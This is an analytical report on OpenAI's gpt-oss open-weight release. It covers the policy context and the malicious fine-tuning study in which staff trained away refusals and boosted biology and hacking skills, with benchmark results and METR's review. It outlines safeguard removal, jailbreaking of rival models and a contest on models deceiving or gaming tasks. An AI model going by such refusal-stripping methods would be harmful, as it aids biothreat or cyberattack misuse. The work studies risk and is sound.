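The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July and reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gave several practical reasons to encourage open weights. Start-ups could use such models without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments could keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics could run rigorous experiments. The White House also wanted America to have "leading open models founded on American values", and saw "geostrategic value" in them because they might become global standards.

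The government strongly encouraged publishing weights but did not order or pay anyone to do so, leaving the decision "fundamentally up to the developer". Four of its five recommended actions were about computing power and research. The fifth was for NTIA, which had weighed the risks of open weights a year before, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-weight models. The plan's passage on open weights lists benefits but no dangers, though other parts cover biosecurity and national security tests.

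Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the plan's support for open-sourcing unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. The plan came almost four months after Altman's promise, and OpenAI had intended to launch the model in June, then in mid-July, before the plan was published. The plan therefore cannot have caused the decision, though it made the release more welcome, and OpenAI may have sensed this support earlier.

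The company nevertheless presented the models in August as if it had made them for the occasion, writing that they were "designed to meet that moment" and to match American policy priorities. It called AI models "a form of soft power" and hoped that free ones would persuade "swing states", apparently meaning countries that might choose either American or Chinese technology. Altman said he was excited for the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". OpenAI also had a commercial interest in those countries, because it was offering the models through OpenAI for Countries, its programme for helping foreign governments build AI infrastructure.

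### What OpenAI promised before the tests

On 31 March Altman said that OpenAI would evaluate the model under its Preparedness Framework, like any other, and do "extra work given that we know this model will be modified". Johannes Heidecke, who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote that the company would "not release models we believe pose catastrophic risks". He added that OpenAI was studying hostile fine-tuning in particular and would have outside experts test the model, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is planning on launching its first open-weight model in years*.

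Altman made larger promises about the model's abilities on 11 April, in a live interview that TED published as *OpenAI’s Sam Altman talks ChatGPT, AI agents and superintelligence* (2025). Search Engine Journal quoted him saying that the model would be "near the frontier" and better than any open model then available. He admitted that OpenAI had been "late to act". He expected some people to use the model in ways that he and his audience would not like, and he accepted this as a tradeoff of releasing it.

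| Question | What OpenAI had said by the end of April 2025 | What it did or reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| How capable? | Better than any existing open model | Better at reasoning than open models of similar size |
| What size? | Undecided; OpenAI was consulting developers | Two sizes, for a laptop and for one large graphics processor |
| What licence? | No limit on large services like the one in Meta's licence | Apache 2.0, with a usage policy |
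| Which safety tests? | The Preparedness Framework and unspecified extra work | The usual tests, plus fine-tuning for biology and hacking |
| What would stop the release? | A belief that the model posed "catastrophic risks" | OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model stayed below its High level |

OpenAI had committed to publishing a strong model and said it would cancel only for a very serious danger. In the March posts, Altman and Heidecke did not say what test result would count as catastrophic or who would decide. The Preparedness Framework supplied part of the answer, but OpenAI dropped mass manipulation from its critical risks in April, so propaganda, which the company had worried about with GPT-2, was unlikely to stop the release of gpt-oss.

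In March OpenAI could not have known how dangerous the model would become after fine-tuning, because it had not finished the model, so the later tests do not explain why it made the promise. The reasons that Altman, Lightcap and Lehane gave that spring were about customers, rivals and politics. They did not cite new evidence that open weights were safer than OpenAI had once thought. Announcing a plan before testing it can be sensible, but each time Altman repeated the promise, cancelling became more embarrassing, which gave OpenAI a reason to hope for reassuring results. ASCII.jp noted that he repeated the promise at a US Senate committee hearing.

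### The two delays

The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that OpenAI had meant to release the model before the end of June. On 10 June Altman moved the release to later in the summer. He attributed the delay to research, writing that his team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing" that needed more time, but he did not explain what it was, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model*.

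He announced the second delay on Friday 11 July, with the launch due the following week. He wrote that OpenAI needed to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long that would take. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, as quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. He added, "This is new for us." OpenAI had released the weights of GPT-2, but that model was far too weak to raise the same worries about biology or hacking. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, said "This one can't be deprecated," meaning that OpenAI could not retire the model after releasing it.

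Of OpenAI's actions in these months, the July delay is the best evidence that safety affected its timetable. The delay was bad publicity. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, described it as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep pace with Chinese open models. If OpenAI had cared only about answering DeepSeek, it would probably have launched on time.

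Still, outsiders had only OpenAI's word that safety was the reason for the delay. Altman did not name the high-risk areas or say what earlier tests had found, and OpenAI could also have used the extra weeks to improve the models. TechCrunch had reported in April that some AI ethicists accused OpenAI of rushing the safety tests of its other recent models, so a public delay for safety helped to answer its critics. OpenAI released the models about three weeks after the date it had missed. It had evidently set that date before it was satisfied with the tests.

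### OpenAI's own reasons

At the launch, OpenAI gave access, research and its mission as its main reasons for releasing the models. The argument about access has substance, because free weights help small organisations and poorer countries that cannot afford a paid service, and they suit governments whose laws require data to stay in the country. Before the release, OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake to learn how organisations would use the models on their own machines. OpenAI had objected in 2020 that few people could run its models, but this no longer applied, since gpt-oss-20b runs on a good laptop. However, Mistral AI and others had shown well before 2025 that a useful open model could be small.

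The research argument is more specific to this release. OpenAI did not directly train the models' written reasoning to look acceptable. Its researchers believe such training could make a model's reasoning a poor guide to misbehaviour. With the full reasoning and the weights, outside researchers can build and test their own monitoring systems. An API would not have given them the same freedom to experiment. OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in the models.

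OpenAI's mission is a weaker explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that open and closed models together would help ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. But the mission had stayed the same for nearly ten years, including when OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed, so it cannot explain a change in 2025, although OpenAI may have changed its mind about how to achieve it. Altman made a judgement of that sort in his launch post, quoted by Sherwood News: "We believe far more good than bad will come from it."

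Two weeks later, he told journalists more directly that without OpenAI's release, the world would have been "mostly built on Chinese open source models". He said this was not the only factor, "but that loomed large", according to a CNBC report that Newsio (2025) republished. NDTV named the competitors as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

Altman's account fits the timing well and is more candid than the language about benefiting humanity. It was also convenient in the summer of 2025, when the White House wanted American companies to publish open models. Evans offered a less flattering explanation, that for Altman "relevance might be more important than principles". Chinese open models threatened both America's influence and OpenAI's business, and Altman's remark does not distinguish between the two threats.

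At the launch, OpenAI declined to publish comparisons of gpt-oss with DeepSeek or Qwen on standard capability benchmarks, telling reporters that others could draw their own conclusions. This was an odd omission for a company that wanted to win developers away from those models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*, OpenAI did compare gpt-oss with Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 in its safety paper, to argue that the release would add little to the dangers of models already publicly available.

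## How did OpenAI test the worst that attackers could do with gpt-oss?

To simulate attackers before the release, OpenAI's staff took a nearly finished copy of gpt-oss-120b, trained away its refusals, and then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) named this method malicious fine-tuning (MFT) in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. The method made the model much more forthcoming about biological threats but hardly changed its skill at hacking.

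### What High capability means

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company had revised that April, set the standard that gpt-oss had to meet. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Propaganda, the misuse that had worried the company in 2019, did not fit that definition, so the MFT study did not cover it.

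OpenAI tracks a danger under the framework if it is plausible, measurable, severe, beyond what people could do with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical capability if it could open an unprecedented route to such harm.

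- **Biology and chemistry:** A High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background in the subject. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.
- **Cybersecurity:** A High model removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks. It might automate a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the search for useful software flaws and the attacks that exploit them. A Critical model could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems.

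In biology, OpenAI compares the help a model gives with what someone could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The rating of gpt-oss would not be lower just because a novice could get the same help from DeepSeek's R1. The High level therefore measures something close to absolute risk.

A separate clause on marginal risk allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI did not need the clause for gpt-oss, which it rated below High.

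OpenAI can sell access to a model rated High only after adding safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, such as refusals that withstand jailbreaks, monitoring of use, and limiting access to trusted customers. None of these works once the weights are public, so a High rating would probably have prevented the release of an open-weight model.

OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence before recommending a rating. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the MFT method and pointed out that OpenAI has not published the thresholds for High, so outsiders cannot repeat the judgement.

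OpenAI's closed models have since moved up this scale. OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had rated GPT-5.6-Sol High in cybersecurity and could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, was Critical.

### Why testing the released version misleads

One of OpenAI's tests asks for long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. As released, the gpt-oss models score about 0% on it because they refuse every question, so testing only that version would not have measured their knowledge. After OpenAI's staff trained away the refusals, gpt-oss-120b scored 62.5%, according to Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a third-party summary that lists the study's scores.

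Other people soon removed the refusals too. The Centre for Future Generations reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since the release.

The problem also grows as models improve. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues compared safeguarded and modified versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. They found that the gap in dangerous abilities between the two versions widened with size, because small models have few such abilities even without safeguards.

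OpenAI's April framework already called for a tougher test. Staff should try to draw out everything from a model that a realistic attacker could, for example by fine-tuning it if OpenAI will release its weights.

### The imagined attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows how to train models, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget, but cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The release matters most to this kind of attacker, because a group that could build such a model would gain little from it, and someone with no training skills could do little more than download a version that others had modified.

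More than money defines that middle group. At $2 per chip-hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost $4.2 million, which a seven-figure budget might cover. But the attacker would also need trillions of tokens of text, a team that knows how to run such a job, and money for failed experiments.

OpenAI gave its stand-in attackers better tools than most real attackers would have. They used the company's internal system for training its o-series reasoning models, such as o3, and ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting. They did not do the same with gpt-oss-20b, presumably because it was the weaker model.

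### Removing refusals and training for biology

The stand-in attackers used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts at a task and a grader scores them. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says it chose this method because it adds new skills without disturbing how the model reasons.

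In the first stage, the researchers rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on general tests held steady. OpenAI calls the result a "helpful-only" model and also makes such versions of its closed models for testing.

In the second stage, they trained the biology version to search the web as it reasoned, because earlier work had shown that browsing raises scores on questions about biological threats. They also trained it on public sets of biology questions, material from human experts, and laboratory procedures with mistakes that o3 had inserted for the model to find. They added the faulty procedures because, in early experiments, the model trailed human experts most at this kind of troubleshooting. OpenAI has kept the modified models private and describes the training data only in outline, since a full account would have served as instructions.

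The researchers did not use MFT for the framework's remaining field, AI research. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss on many programming and research tasks, so the researchers expected little gain from more training of that kind. A model rated High in this field would help OpenAI as much as giving each of its researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Neither the ordinary version of gpt-oss nor the version without refusals came close to that level.

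### How the biology version scored

OpenAI compared the biology version with a version of o3 that also did not refuse requests and had a web browser. It also tested three Chinese open models for comparison: R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1; Moonshot AI's Kimi K2; and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them a browser, but it used jailbreaks to get past their refusals.

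Its main tests were:

- **Tacit knowledge:** multiple-choice questions about things that people usually learn at the laboratory bench or from colleagues.
- **Long-form threat questions:** written answers about five stages of creating a biological threat, which a language model marks against experts' rubrics.
- **ProtocolQA:** 108 published laboratory procedures, each with a serious error added. The model reads what went wrong and has to explain how to fix it.
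- **TroubleshootingBench:** similar questions about unpublished procedures.

The expert scores below come from OpenAI, and the models' scores from Paper Notes. All are percentages.

| | Tacit knowledge | Long-form threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, unmodified | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
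| Full biology version | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 (80th percentile); 80 (consensus) | About 20 | 42 (median); 54 (higher baseline) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

On tacit knowledge, the biology version beat the 80th percentile of experts, the score that only a fifth of them exceed. It fell short of the experts' consensus score of 80%, which treats the answer most of them chose as the group's answer. Consensus is harder to beat because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Wallace and colleagues put their model one point ahead of o3, while o3 is ahead in the model card and the scores above, but a difference of about a point means little.

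The long-form questions are the closest of the four tests to weapon-making. Experts scored about 20% on them, and every model that answered them scored more than three times as high. A detailed rubric probably favors thorough written answers, so these scores don't show that the models know three times as much as an expert. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking, which anyone could already download, both beat the biology version of gpt-oss without fine-tuning.

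The models did much worse on ProtocolQA. The biology version solved about 30 of the 108 problems, while the median among 19 scientists with doctorates was about 45. OpenAI also gives a higher score of 54% for the scientists, which it describes in the model card as their consensus, but Wallace and colleagues describe it as the 80th percentile. The model scored far below both the median and the 54%, so this disagreement doesn't change the result.

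OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for this study because a model may have seen published procedures in training or may find them online. Scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used, changing several steps in any that came from a publication. For each procedure, they wrote three questions that described a mistake, such as grinding up tissue the wrong way, and the failed result. Twelve other experts answered one question per procedure, and the models answered the same 52. The biology version got about 13 right and o3 about 17. The 80th percentile of the experts was about 19, so even good specialists failed most of the questions.

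With only 12 experts, that mark depends on the scores of two or three of them. A model can score below it and still match an average specialist, which would help a novice considerably. Still, the biology version fell well short of it, and a person who cannot work out why an experiment failed will struggle to make anything dangerous.

OpenAI's rating in biology depended heavily on these two troubleshooting tests. Every model also beat the average human score of 40% on a virology test. METR noted that o3 had already scored higher than experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA.

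Most of the gains came from removing refusals and adding the browser. On the tacit-knowledge test, browsing added 8.4 points and the extra biology training added another 0.3. On ProtocolQA, the model scored 1.7 points higher after all the changes than the unmodified version, a difference of about two questions. Asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common answer did not raise its tacit-knowledge score.

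### SecureBio's outside tests

OpenAI also had SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological security, test the modified model. One comparison was Perplexity's Deep Research, a product that combined DeepSeek's R1 with web search. This was a fairer opponent than R1 alone, because the gpt-oss version could browse too. Paper Notes gives these percentages:

| Test | Full biology version | DeepSeek R1 with browsing | o3 |
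|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36.4 | 44.8 | not reported |
| Work with human pathogens | 53.6 | 50.6 | 49.0 |
| Molecular biology methods | 48.8 | 44.3 | 47.5 |
| Rare specialist knowledge | 47.9 | 43.1 | 54.8 |

The biology version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with browsing on three of the tests, but more than 8 points lower on virology. It scored slightly higher than o3 on two of the three tests with a comparison. SecureBio also set longer design tasks and had people test the model manually. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that the modified gpt-oss generally outperformed R1 but was less reliable than o3 and showed less depth.

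The extra biology training did not help much here either. Without it, the browsing version scored slightly higher on three of the four tests, including virology (38.2%), where the version with no browser scored 42.2%. These differences are small for tests of this size (the virology set had 101 questions), but a real attacker would keep whichever version worked best.

### Why halving the biology data made little difference

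OpenAI had also tried to limit the information in gpt-oss before anyone could tamper with it. The company reused filters from GPT-4o to remove harmful text from the training data, especially hazardous biosecurity information, and halved the amount of biology data. The measured effect was small; according to Paper Notes, gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained on considerably more biology text.

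There are several likely reasons. Halving a large collection of text mostly removes repetition. If 200 pages explain how a virus enters a cell, a model that reads 100 of them will probably still learn it. A browser can supply many of the missing facts, and the fine-tuning restored some biology knowledge. The tests on which gpt-oss scored low also depend on practical experience that people rarely write down, so more text might not have raised those scores.

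The comparison with o4-mini is also a weak way to measure the effect, because the two models differ in other ways. A better experiment would train two copies of gpt-oss, one on all the biology data and one on half of it, and attack both in the same way.

Filtering may still be useful. The promising results in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concern removing dangerous material, not reducing biology data in general. Wallace and colleagues suggested that training gpt-oss on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might make it more dangerous than their version. If so, the filter helped, but an attacker who collected similar documents could undo part of its effect.

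### How the hacking version scored

The researchers trained the hacking version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles that security specialists use for practice and competition. Each one hides a piece of text, the flag, in a program or on a server, and the player has to break in to read it. The model worked in an isolated computer with standard security tools and could also browse the web. Since many solutions are online, the researchers had o3 list the sites that carried them. They blocked those sites, along with pages that contained a flag, and saw no cheating.

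OpenAI then tested the model on harder, professional-level challenges, counting a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. The training seemed to raise the score slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also built five simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. In one, it must break into an online shop and move from machine to machine. No model completed any of the five without help. The sources differ on whether models succeeded when OpenAI gave them hints in the form of a rough plan. Wallace and colleagues reported that scores were zero unless the models had hints, but according to a caption in the model card, no model succeeded even with them. OpenAI classed four of the five networks as easy or light. A High model could automate attacks on reasonably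 well-defended targets, so failing on easy ones without help is good evidence that gpt-oss was not High.

Fine-tuning did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so training it not to refuse made no difference. The version fine-tuned for hacking did not try to browse the web in 74% of its runs, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. It failed mostly because it wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, ignored hints or abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked security knowledge. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work through long tasks, and fine-tuning on a few hundred puzzles did not fix these habits.

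The researchers also trained the model on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and had it propose several next steps and pick the best one. No method added more than four percentage points.

### What repeated attempts could achieve

An attacker with the weights can also run the model again and again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

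1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A model that usually fails on a single attempt can therefore still be useful to someone who keeps trying.

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a puzzle once will often misunderstand it again. Wallace and colleagues allowed for this by replacing *k* with *k*^α, estimating α from the results. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would count as only ten independent ones, and the chance of success in the example would fall from 63% to about 10%.

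OpenAI's researchers used their fitted curve to make what they called a naive estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Whether that many attempts are practical depends on the target. Someone looking for flaws in a copy of open-source software can keep trying in private for as long as their computing budget allows, but hundreds of failed break-ins on a company's live network would probably alert its defenders.

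### What the researchers may have missed

Wallace and colleagues accepted that they might not have reached the "worst case" in their study's title. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The hacking set, for instance, had plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no real examples of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. They also used simple tools, although other researchers had improved hacking results by organising models into teams or giving them specialised software.

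In the framework, OpenAI similarly treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model. If somebody found a better technique after the release of gpt-oss, OpenAI could repeat the tests but could no longer act on the results.

Many of the tests also used harmless tasks as substitutes for dangerous ones. OpenAI could not ask novices to make a pathogen, so it measured skills that such a project would need. Some scores had margins of error several points wide. The researchers also judged how much a model adds to the danger only by its test scores, though an attacker might prefer a model that is easier to fine-tune or makes up fewer facts.

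### OpenAI's two conclusions

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning (MFT). This claim about absolute risk relied largely on a comparison with o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below High, so a model generally weaker than o3 should be below High too. The reasoning holds only if o3's rating was right, and o3 was not far from the High threshold in biology. In June 2025 OpenAI was already preparing stronger safeguards because its models were approaching High in that field.

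OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, which is a claim about marginal risk. The biology version was often the strongest open model in the tests, but on most tests at least one existing model came close without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the Chinese models as well would probably have narrowed or closed the gap. Wallace and colleagues still wrote that gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities".

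Two models released during the testing strengthened this conclusion. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the biology version of gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking then came out, and in OpenAI's own follow-up tests, both were competitive with the biology version. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance.

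A developer needs both findings because neither implies the other. If a rival had already published a High model, gpt-oss could have been High and still added almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each a small step beyond the last, could bring open models to High or Critical. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace. They called for ways to stop users from tuning models for dangerous work, and for better defences in society at large. In 2026 The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* put the best open models only a few months behind the leading closed ones, so the August 2025 comparison is now out of date.

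The study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, later appeared at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the abstract of that version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) reported the same main findings but drew a different conclusion from them. In August 2025 they had written that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In 2026 they wrote that the results led them to believe that the "net new harm" from the release "is limited". The new wording suits a scientific paper better because it concerns the model's effects rather than the company's decisions, but it also removes the abstract's only statement that the tests had influenced the release.

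## How well do the tests support the decision to release?

OpenAI simulated attacks on its own model more thoroughly than its competitors did on theirs. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it before release as an attacker would. But outsiders cannot fully check OpenAI's conclusion, because the company has not published the scores that would count as High capability in biology, and its outside reviewers worked within narrow limits.

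### METR's review

METR published its account of the review in October 2025, eleven weeks after the release. OpenAI had asked only for suggestions that improved the simulated attack or added tests. The suggestions also had to concern catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI's staff could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also did not consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had imagined, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and shares the result for others to build on.

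The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from o4-mini, a closed model on which OpenAI had tried the method first. They could also question the researchers in a one-hour session. In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says it engaged them to "review and validate" its method, but METR describes its own role more modestly.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI had it remove one passage about how the published paper differed from the confidential draft. The passage concerned OpenAI's criteria for High, the subject METR was least satisfied with.

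METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It reports that OpenAI claimed in the model card to have adopted nine of the 17, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. The nine may come from a misreading of the model card, where OpenAI counts 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang together. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of those, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called urgent.

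The review improved the tests. METR asked for checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find mistakes in published laboratory procedures, and OpenAI replaced a version that had made models look better than they were. OpenAI also made the simulated attack stronger by adding training data that resembled ProtocolQA. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth.

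### The unpublished threshold

OpenAI only partly followed the recommendation to give clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning thresholds it had set before seeing the results. It did not say what they were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them. Pre-registration stops a developer from changing a threshold to suit a score, but only someone who has seen the threshold can confirm that it didn't change. METR suggested that developers could at least show their thresholds to outside reviewers before testing begins.

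Without the thresholds, some of the scores are hard to interpret. On the tacit-knowledge test, the version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology scored above the 80th percentile of experts but below their consensus. Whether it reached the High mark on that test depends on which of the two OpenAI uses as the threshold.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests. ProtocolQA was therefore the clearest evidence that o3 itself was below High. One reviewer recommended leaving ProtocolQA out of the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that omitting it would leave a major gap. OpenAI was right to keep the test, but a safety rating that depends so heavily on one imperfect test is fragile.

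OpenAI made the rating less fragile by adding TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures. For this test it did publish an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of its 12 experts' scores. The biology version scored 25.7%, which is 10.7 points lower. But the test has only 52 questions, so the margin of error at that score is about 12 points, slightly more than the gap. The ProtocolQA result is firmer because the biology version scored about 14 points below the median expert, with a margin of error of between eight and nine points.

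*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) criticises developers for often leaving out a safety margin, a buffer below the danger level that allows for testing errors and later improvements. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for one. If OpenAI had subtracted ten points from its TroubleshootingBench threshold, the biology version would have passed by less than one point.

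OpenAI also had reason to think the High threshold in biology was close. It had rated o3 below High, but in July 2025, shortly before releasing gpt-oss, it began treating ChatGPT agent, a closed system, as High.

### Was the comparison with rival models fair?

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for biology and gave it a web browser, but it mostly tested the Chinese open models without either. This makes the Chinese models look less dangerous than they would be in an attacker's hands, and so exaggerates how much risk gpt-oss adds. Overstating that risk is the safer error in a safety test. Wallace and colleagues point out that a competitor that still beats gpt-oss despite this disadvantage is more capable.

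The argument works well for the long-form questions about biological threats, where DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking scored higher than the biology version, but not for troubleshooting, where gpt-oss was ahead. Even the unmodified gpt-oss-120b scored 23.0% on TroubleshootingBench, compared with 18.4% for R1-0528, the best of the Chinese models. Neither model had extra training or a browser, and Wallace and colleagues found the difference statistically significant. The unmodified model also led on ProtocolQA, by 26.5% to 23.8%.

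Fine-tuning the Chinese models might not have closed the gap on TroubleshootingBench. All of OpenAI's changes together raised gpt-oss's score by only 2.7 points, and the same gain would have taken R1-0528 to about 21%.

OpenAI wrote in the model card that on most biology evaluations another open model scored "at or near" gpt-oss-120b. That is accurate, but the main exception was troubleshooting, the skill OpenAI relied on most when it rated gpt-oss below High. If poor troubleshooting is what stops a novice from making a weapon, gpt-oss advanced what open models could do where it mattered most. But the improvement was only about five points, and every model failed most of the questions.

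### Could an attacker get more out of the model?

On the day of the release, Eric Wallace said on X that the study estimated a rough "upper bound" on possible harm (Infosecurity Magazine, 2025). This claim was too confident because OpenAI's own framework treats any such result as a lower bound.

Still, most of the extra methods that OpenAI's researchers tried hardly helped, which suggests that they had got most of what those methods could give. This is weaker evidence about methods they didn't try. Casper and colleagues list several ways of altering a model besides fine-tuning, such as merging it with another model or deleting some of its weights, and say that researchers have not yet studied these properly as attacks.

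OpenAI adopted only two of the six additional tests that METR proposed. One reviewer urged it to let the model make several attempts at each task in every evaluation and pick the best. OpenAI tried this only in part, because it expected little further gain.

Attackers have much more time than OpenAI's researchers did, and their tools will keep improving. But other developers will keep publishing better models, and a serious attacker would presumably switch to one of those rather than spend years improving gpt-oss. The risk from abilities the tests missed was therefore probably greatest in the first months after the release.

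### What the tests left out

OpenAI tested gpt-oss for AI self-improvement, the third danger in its framework, but without fine-tuning the model to be better at it. The model had to fix faults in real software, reproduce code changes made by OpenAI's engineers and replicate published AI research. It scored two percentage points below o4-mini on the engineers' changes, and o3 and o4-mini did best across the three tests. The lack of fine-tuning matters less here than the other omissions, because a model's refusals do not interfere with ordinary programming.

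Using harmless tasks in place of real attacks is a more serious weakness. It matters little for hacking, because a model that fails on easy simulated networks is unlikely to succeed against a bank. A low score is less reassuring in biology, where the experts also failed most of the TroubleshootingBench questions. OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps a novice, but it mainly compared gpt-oss with people who had doctorates. If a novice could solve 5% of such problems alone and 20% with the model's help, the model would have quadrupled the novice's success rate while remaining worse than most experts.

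A more direct test would give novices a harmless laboratory project and compare those with the model to those without it. OpenAI's framework mentions laboratory studies as one way to check automated scores, but the company reported none for gpt-oss. Such a study would have been slow and expensive, but it would have come much closer to measuring what OpenAI's definition describes.

An attacker could also use several models together. If a closed model answered 15 of a project's 20 questions and refused five, the attacker would need an open model only for those five. A reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate how well such a combination would perform. OpenAI declined because most of its test questions were harmless and closed models rarely refuse those, so the result would have revealed little. That was a fair reason, but it also shows that the tests were far from a real attack.

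Another result is somewhat reassuring. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test incorrectly and only 17% correctly. Such a model would be a poor guide for a novice who cannot recognise its mistakes. However, web access should reduce the errors, and o4-mini did almost as badly (75% incorrect).

### What researchers have learned since the release

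Outsiders soon removed the models' refusals, as OpenAI had expected. OpenAI's conclusions about biology and hacking are harder to check. Anyone can fine-tune the published weights, but other researchers cannot repeat the study exactly because OpenAI has kept its tacit-knowledge questions and some of its training data private.

On the day of the release, OpenAI opened a $500,000 contest that gave entrants three weeks to look for new faults in gpt-oss-20b, such as deceiving users, hiding its goals or cheating on tasks to earn a higher score. Such findings are useful, but they do not show whether someone could fine-tune the larger model to help make a weapon.

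Researchers have made more progress on whether filtering the training text can protect an open model. OpenAI's filtering had made little measurable difference to gpt-oss, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reported much better results. The filtered models kept their general knowledge but did no better than chance on one kind of question about biological threats, in which the model completes a statement without a list of options.

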